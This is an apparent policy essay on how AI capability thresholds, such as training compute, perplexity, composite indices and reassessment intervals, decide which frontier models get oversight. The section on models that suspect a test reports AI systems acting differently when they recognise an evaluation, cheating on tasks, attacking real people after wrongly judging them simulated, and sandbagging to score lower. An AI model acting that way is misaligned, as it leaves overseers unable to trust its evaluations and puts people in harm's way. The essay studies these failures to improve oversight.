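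The system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 put both models below the research threshold because neither was close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and the company saw no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also compared the model's score on a capability index with the historical trend. The score was above the trend, but by about as much as Mythos Preview's had been, so progress did not seem to be compounding. METR's own tests of both models produced findings consistent with Anthropic's.

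By November the second reason looked much weaker. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three, and objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded, then on a simple reading AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below two. But METR's range is too wide to show which side of the line the model is on. Anthropic kept the model below the line, though in May 2025 it would have resolved a doubt like this by applying the stricter safeguards.

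Anthropic can also call a result inconclusive instead of placing a model above or below the line. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for a higher tier of Anthropic's manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test. OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitBench, and responded by building a harder test and adding restrictions while it waited for the results. A policy should state which safeguards apply while a result is inconclusive, since otherwise a saturated test can leave a capable model below the line indefinitely.

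### Models that suspect a test

Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

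The figure shows how often the model suspects a test when it is being tested, but not whether it can tell a test from real work. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real jobs, and saw equal numbers of tests and jobs, its suspicion would be right only about 52% of the time. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changes what the model does.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a check in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test. Those signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

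*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. The task offered an obvious chance to cheat, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the task measured the behaviour of AI agents cut the rate to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and the post calls its findings very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test that looks like a test is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra never went after off-limits targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol often did, but Astra could have done this because it was well behaved or because it recognised the test.

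A model can also be wrong to suspect that a situation is simulated. During a UK AISI hacking test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be hurt. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

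All of this concerns behaviour, whereas most thresholds concern ability. A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its ability score only if it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to. That isn't evidence that Astra ever does so on its own, and Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did notice that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, but it did not think this significantly changed its conclusions.

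A model near a threshold could drop below it by underperforming slightly. If it could pass 55% of a set of tasks but deliberately failed one in ten of those, it would score 49.5%, below a 50% warning line. A model can fail on purpose but can't fake breaking into a computer, so high scores remain fairly trustworthy, while low scores from the most capable models deserve more suspicion than they used to. A sensible precaution is to investigate whenever a new model scores below a weaker predecessor, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5's virology result.

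## Whether one number can pick out the dangerous models

Thresholds based on training computation are attractive partly because the amount is easy to work out in advance and a model can't change it, as it can change a test result by deliberately doing badly. But a threshold helps an oversight body only if models above it are much more likely to be dangerous than models below it. By the end of 2026 there was good reason to doubt that this was true of the American threshold, 10²⁶ operations.

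### Working out the number

The usual formula, six operations per parameter for each training token, puts a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's line of 10²⁵. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the EU's line, but less than half of California's.

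The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the developer of the smaller model added 12% more compute for reinforcement learning, the total would be just over 10²⁵. So it matters that California's definition, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, also counts later training.

Using a model's total number of parameters can also overstate its training compute. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only those. For example, a model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion per token. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the correct result would be 4.5 × 10²⁴. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10²⁵, which is 20 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's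 threshold.

### What the number leaves out

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate how much computation the company's models need. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier of AI ability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research.

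backslashN (2026) writes in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of unreleased training runs, replied that "most" means the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed the threshold.

One model above the training-compute threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but duties tied to particular models, such as publishing a report at release, would not apply to its models below the threshold. IT之家 also reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If that is right, the law did not cover the year's best-known AI break-in because the models involved were trained with too little compute.

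Like better algorithms, distillation can make the amount of computation a poor guide to danger. It can give a small model abilities that a larger model's developer used an enormous amount of computation to produce, but the formula counts only the small model's own parameters and tokens.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable with relatively little computation, because the model already has much of the knowledge it needs and is learning to use it. California's definition includes the computation from this stage, but it counts every operation equally, whether the operation trains a model to plan a long attack or to predict the next word of a recipe.

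People can also spend more computation when they use a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 2 × 10¹⁷ to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one couldn't, but the training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also points out that the EU's threshold and Biden's revoked order both ignored the computation spent using a model.

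Finally, the formula measures how much data a model learned from, regardless of what the data was about. A small model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses could worry a biologist more than a large chatbot. That is why Biden's order set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is false at the frontier, and cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. Both are right about comparisons between leading models, which may differ threefold in computation and much more in their methods. But larger differences in computation are still informative. Nobody has built anything like GPT-6 Astra with 10²² FLOP, and McCandlish still calls computation an important foundation for AI research.

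### How many models are over each line

No one has a reliable current count of the models above each threshold, because developers usually keep their training computation secret. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023, and in 2024 developers announced about two a month. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶; xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably among the first. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would be above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

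These numbers depend on outsiders' estimates, which can be badly wrong. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but after McCandlish's announcement he assumed they took a quarter as much. Similar overestimates for other companies would make the published counts and forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP too high.

The number of models over each threshold is still almost certain to grow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the computation used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training run 20 months from now would use about ten times as much computation as the largest today. A fixed threshold that covers only the leading models now would by then cover many models well behind the leaders.

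This is why some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, propose raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Regular review is a good idea, but McCandlish's figures are a strong argument against 10²⁶. That threshold would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the European Commission would have had to designate the dangerous ones individually.

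### Computation as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds argue that an oversight body can use them to decide which models to examine. They no longer claim that a number can identify the dangerous ones. Ansari, for example, calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that has to be followed by something else.

A number that is too imprecise to settle which models are dangerous can still be useful for choosing which ones to test. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 10 are dangerous. A training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers 60 models, nine of them dangerous, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers 15, six of them dangerous. If every model above the threshold faces the full set of duties, the higher threshold has better precision, because 40% of the models it covers are dangerous, compared with 15% for the lower one. If reviewers test the models above the threshold before deciding,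 the lower threshold is much better, because it misses one dangerous model instead of four and still reduces the number of models to test from 200 to 60.

A filter should therefore be set low and place little burden on the developers it catches. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ is suitably low. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks the company trains its models more efficiently. That makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of choosing the number to target its rivals.

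The argument also needs a second stage, which California doesn't have. Its filter only selects which companies have to grade themselves.

Supporters of a computation threshold also tend to overstate how well outsiders can check the number. Ansari accepts that computation is easier to measure than data or algorithms, but finds that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. Chips that securely meter their own work would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. If dangerous models need less computation than governments assumed, as backslashN fears, international agreements that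 monitor only the largest clusters of chips will become inadequate sooner.

### How well a model predicts text

A measure based on what the model has learned would avoid some of these problems. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one called perplexity and argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

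Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and because there are four tokens, the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

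Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 gives a loss of about 1.39. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best recent models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for GPT-4. The scores are low partly because the test text is computer code, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

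Unlike a compute threshold, this measure still works when algorithms improve. If a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.76 with a third of the computation, the loss is still 0.76. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is much better than computation for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around.

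It is much less clear where a limit should go. According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and more transformative abilities are likely between 0.68 and 0.70. But the 0.76 figure was an observation after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A body that set its limit at 0.70 would be guessing, as would one that chose 10²⁶.

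Perplexity is also nearly useless for detecting narrow, dangerous knowledge, because it is an average. If one token in 10,000 of the test text concerned making pathogens, and a model's loss on those tokens fell from 4 to 1, its overall loss would fall by only 0.0003. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was more than 250 times as large. If the test text were all code, the model's knowledge of pathogens might not affect the score at all.

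It is also difficult to compare different companies' models by loss per token, because the models divide text into different tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the two models predicted the passage equally well. Testers can correct for this by measuring loss per character instead. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how its own models divide text, and OpenAI admits it had little test data.

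### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's proposal as limits based on "loss and other measurements", so OpenAI was not asking to rely on loss alone. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

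The main problem with loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures Anthropic used to show this. They pair loss with a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
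| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, scores 15.5 points higher in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the models in the table but ranks third in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

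This evidence is convincing, but it comes from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was improving quickly and pretraining was not. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped sharply by GPT-6.2. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than the company's best public model. Loss would have been a poor warning sign for most of the past three years, but a fairly good one more recently.

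Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train the model or format the test. Companies usually want their models to do well on benchmarks, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a deliberately silly example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

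The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Rewarding results can teach a model shortcuts that its makers didn't intend. Nobody can test whether companies would respond this way until one adopts a limit, but Ivanov's study gives an idea of how much room a limit would leave for reinforcement learning.

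Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each one's score on Epoch's public index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued with perplexity held constant (95% range 35% to 75%). A limit would therefore have roughly halved the pace at best. The results were much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's complaint that OpenAI's use of code distorts its chart.

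Ivanov warns that the leading closed models may behave differently, and thinks halving the pace might still be worthwhile. But the finding is discouraging for deciding which models need oversight, because a fixed perplexity threshold would become outdated, as a compute threshold does, though for a different reason. A model exactly at the perplexity threshold in 2028 would score about 14 points higher than one at the same threshold in 2026, which is roughly a year of progress for the best open-weight models.

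### Scores that combine many tests

If training computation and perplexity are both stand-ins for ability, an oversight body could try to measure ability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In a simple version, the expected score is

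1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Epoch AI puts every test on the same scale, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they have few tests in common.

The index reflects gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

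A developer can't know a model's score before training it, and even afterwards the score is imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. At Epoch's estimate of 16.6 points of progress a year, that range covers about five months of progress. If the threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

The choice of tests also affects the result. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. A law would have to specify whose index to use and who could add tests to it.

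Like perplexity, a general score can also miss narrow abilities. A model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both. So although a composite index is a better filter than training computation for existing models, reviewers would still have to test for each danger separately.

### Measuring against the current best

A law could also set a threshold that rises with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, a steady enough number for a small agency to plan its work around, while the number above any fixed threshold kept growing.

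However, the largest run may not produce the best model. If a company trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the cut-off would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶, and most of the Claude models from 2026 would fall outside it, including some that had led the field. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner would probably keep secret. A rule based on capability scores, such as "within ten points of the best", would avoid the first problem, but an agency would have to test a model to know whether the rule applied.

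Both kinds of relative rule can also drop a model from oversight while it is as dangerous as ever, as the EU's test can. The law could prevent this by adding a fixed minimum, so that it covered any model near the frontier as well as any model that had ever reached a specified level in hacking or biology.

### Using several numbers

Anthropic wants to replace the single number with several. According to oaoage, the company proposes to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, had already suggested publishing how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

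Several of these describe a company rather than a model. They would help an oversight body decide which laboratory to visit, but if AI performs a quarter of a company's research, that doesn't show which of its five models is responsible. An oversight body could oversee the whole company instead, and California may be moving that way. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet, and for a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

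California's Department of Technology is due to give its first advice on the 10²⁶ threshold. It stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish revealed that most of the year's Claude models fell below it. But the law requires the department to assess recent evidence, so it can still consider his figures.

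## Whether small steps can pass a line unnoticed

A series of small updates can make a model much more dangerous even if no single update is big enough to trigger a new assessment. This problem, called capability creep, can affect any rule based on whether a model is much better than an earlier one, because the answer depends on which earlier model the assessor picks.

### A fourfold rise, a little at a time

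Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the computation, a model trained with it using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company's policy calls for a full reassessment whenever effective compute rises fourfold, and each release has 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before.

| Release | Rise since previous release | Rise since starting model | Rise since last full assessment |
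|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 (reassess) |
| 4 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 34.0 | 5.8 (reassess) |

The company never has to reassess if it compares each model with the previous release, even though six releases have raised effective compute 34-fold. Comparing each model with the last one it fully assessed requires a reassessment at the third release and again at the sixth, so it can't release a model with four times the effective compute of the last assessed one without assessing it.

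Small gains can also accumulate unnoticed within a single release if different teams track different causes. Better training might contribute a factor of 1.8, new tools another 1.5 and longer reasoning another 1.5. The combined increase would be a factor of 4.05, but each team would see only its own part.

Imprecise tests can also hide a gradual increase in capability. If each release scores three points higher than the last on a test with a five-point margin of error, no comparison between consecutive releases will show a significant difference, even though the score rises by 30 points over ten releases.

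OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how much the baseline matters, though its example concerns harmful conversations, not catastrophic risk. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of its predecessor on every test in the main set. It did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance.

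An assessor can keep small steps from passing a line unnoticed by testing every version against a fixed threshold. OpenAI also did this with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It kept the model's High rating for biology, and tests of near-final versions indicated that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High for hacking. GPT-5.4 followed less than four months later, in March 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, and on 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking.

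OpenAI noticed the rise, since it rated some of the models in between as High. This is decent evidence that fixed thresholds can catch even a fast rise over many releases, as long as someone tests each version and the tests are not saturated.

### The intervals that companies set

The early scaling policies set a multiple for how much a model could improve before the company had to test again. OpenAI (2023) chose the smallest. The last column of the table applies each multiple to the 1.8-fold releases above, measuring improvement from the last assessment and ignoring how much time has passed.

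| Policy | When to reassess | First release to trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Second |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Effective compute rises fourfold; also every three months | Third |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of better fine-tuning and similar methods accumulate | Third |
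| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Effective compute rises sixfold; also every three months of fine-tuning progress (both stated as aims) | Fourth |

Anthropic's 2024 policy required comparison with the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, which prevents the kind of creep shown in the first table. The calendar limits were meant to catch improvements that need little training, such as better tools. When Anthropic lengthened its limit from three months to six, it allowed many more of these improvements to build up. At the faster end of METR's estimate, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles in three months and quadruples in six.

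In its 2025 framework, OpenAI replaced the multiple with frequent automated tests and its general rule about a "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold. It explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often. The framework's examples of covered models include small updates only if their capability has risen unexpectedly.

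"Unexpectedly" is a strange condition, because a large rise that everyone expected would be just as dangerous. The general rule should still catch such a model if someone at OpenAI thinks to apply it. The company's newer Frontier Governance Framework is better on this point. In it, OpenAI promises to run automated tests on every covered model before deploying it, regardless of what anyone expects.

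Google DeepMind's 2025 framework replaced the sixfold figure with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. Anthropic's current policy still compares a new release with the models the company has already analysed, which is the right baseline, but it replaces "fourfold" with "significantly" more capable. Anthropic had reasons to drop the old number, which was somewhat arbitrary and relied on effective compute, which is hard to estimate. But without a number, nobody can show that a model has passed the limit, as an outsider with the company's data could have done before.

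### Two releases in the spring of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a safety report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it added no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, according to Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?*. He said the safety considerations were therefore "substantial" but different from those for a frontier model.

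OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was below its thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any of the three areas it tracks, so GPT-4.1, a weaker model, probably didn't either. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so at first outsiders had no published assessment of the stronger model to rely on.

A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger at a particular task. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. That is a large gain in a skill with some relevance to hacking, but GPT-4.1 was no advance on o3. If a company compares every release with its best model, it only has to report on its best model, however capable the others become.

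OpenAI later published a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test scores for its models. The GPT-4.1 results include a score of 0.40 on a set of short factual questions, a test that does not measure what the model could do in hacking or biology.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a small step. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote the company's claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". They also point out that Google promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. That promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its terms would arguably not cover GPT-4.1 if one accepts OpenAI's comparison with o3.

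Google made the model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered this an "experimental" release. Google told journalists on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

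Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. According to Nolan, a longer report came out in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

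Google may well have tested the model properly, and the missing model card is not evidence that the model was dangerous. But "experimental" describes Google's plans for the product, and someone who wanted to misuse the model in March got the same abilities whatever Google called it. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would leave much less room for dispute.

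EU law already comes close to that definition. Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that companies which sign it must give the AI Office their report on the model by then. They may submit the report up to 15 working days late if the office considers them to be acting in good faith and they hand over an interim report at once. Google took about as long, three weeks, but under the code a regulator would have had an interim report from the first day.

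### Changed models in the EU

Before an authority can add up small changes to a model, it has to decide whether the changed version is still the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the original developer does to it afterwards, so the changed version counts as the same model.

Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain a model and then improves it through several rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 8 × 10²³. After the fourth round the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the company could treat each improved version as a new model and count only the latest round, each improved version would be at 8% of the threshold.

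The rule for other companies is much looser. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation, according to the European Commission. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that a company over the limit has duties only for its modification.

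A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models and "should not be unduly burdened" when they make only small changes. This is reasonable for a shop that teaches a model about its products, but the size of a change is a poor test of danger. A modifier can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original.

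The one-third test also seems to apply to each modifier separately. If three companies in a row each added 30% of the original model's training computation, the final model would have 90% more than the original, but none of the three would become a provider. Counting all the changes since the last version that had a responsible provider would fix this, although the last company in the chain might struggle to find out what the others had done.

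Companies that sign the Code of Practice have more detailed obligations. They must run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. These points can depend on time, the computation used to train or run the model, or who has access to it. Companies must also complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another if something materially undermines the reasons for thinking its risks acceptable. The code's examples include more training, new tools and more computation during use. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

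Samwald and colleagues also require a company to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if no single change was material. The company can skip the update if nothing relevant about the model has changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. A model that is similarly safe or safer can also be exempt from outside evaluation.

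The third exemption could have let a company compare version ten with version nine, and version nine with version eight, while many small differences added up. The code mostly prevents this by requiring a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and the new model can't score higher than it on light benchmarks by more than a negligible margin. The older models may never have had a full assessment, but this gap is fairly small, because a model no more capable than one from early 2025 is unlikely to be the one regulators are worried about.

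### When the line moves

A model can also end up on the safe side of a threshold because the developer has moved the threshold. Companies need to revise their thresholds, since nobody could have described the dangers of 2026 accurately in 2023. But a company will often decide that a threshold needs changing just when a model is about to cross it.

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard no longer required protection against some insiders with wide access to the systems that process a model's parameters. That may have been realistic, because few companies could stop such a person. The change would have been more convincing six months earlier, when Anthropic had no model awaiting release under the standard.

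OpenAI had revised its thresholds a month before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing models it rated high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium". The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rating for release took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have counted as medium. But the new policy no longer defines a level to which the company must show the remaining risk has fallen.

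The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks with fixed tiers to the list of subjects for further research. OpenAI argued that a bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. Both points are true, but the second is a reason to ask a government to do the testing. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again.

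Another clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

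The idea of marginal risk gives this clause some support, but the least careful company then sets the minimum for everyone with a similar clause. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 out of 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60. The requirement to be more protective would allow OpenAI to go down to 61, so only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent that. That judgement could also loosen in small steps. A cut from 99 to 98 looks trivial, but it doubles the number of dangerous requests that get through.

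OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and AI research are harder to pass unnoticed in small steps, because they use fixed baselines from 2021 and 2024 instead of comparing each model with last year's tools.

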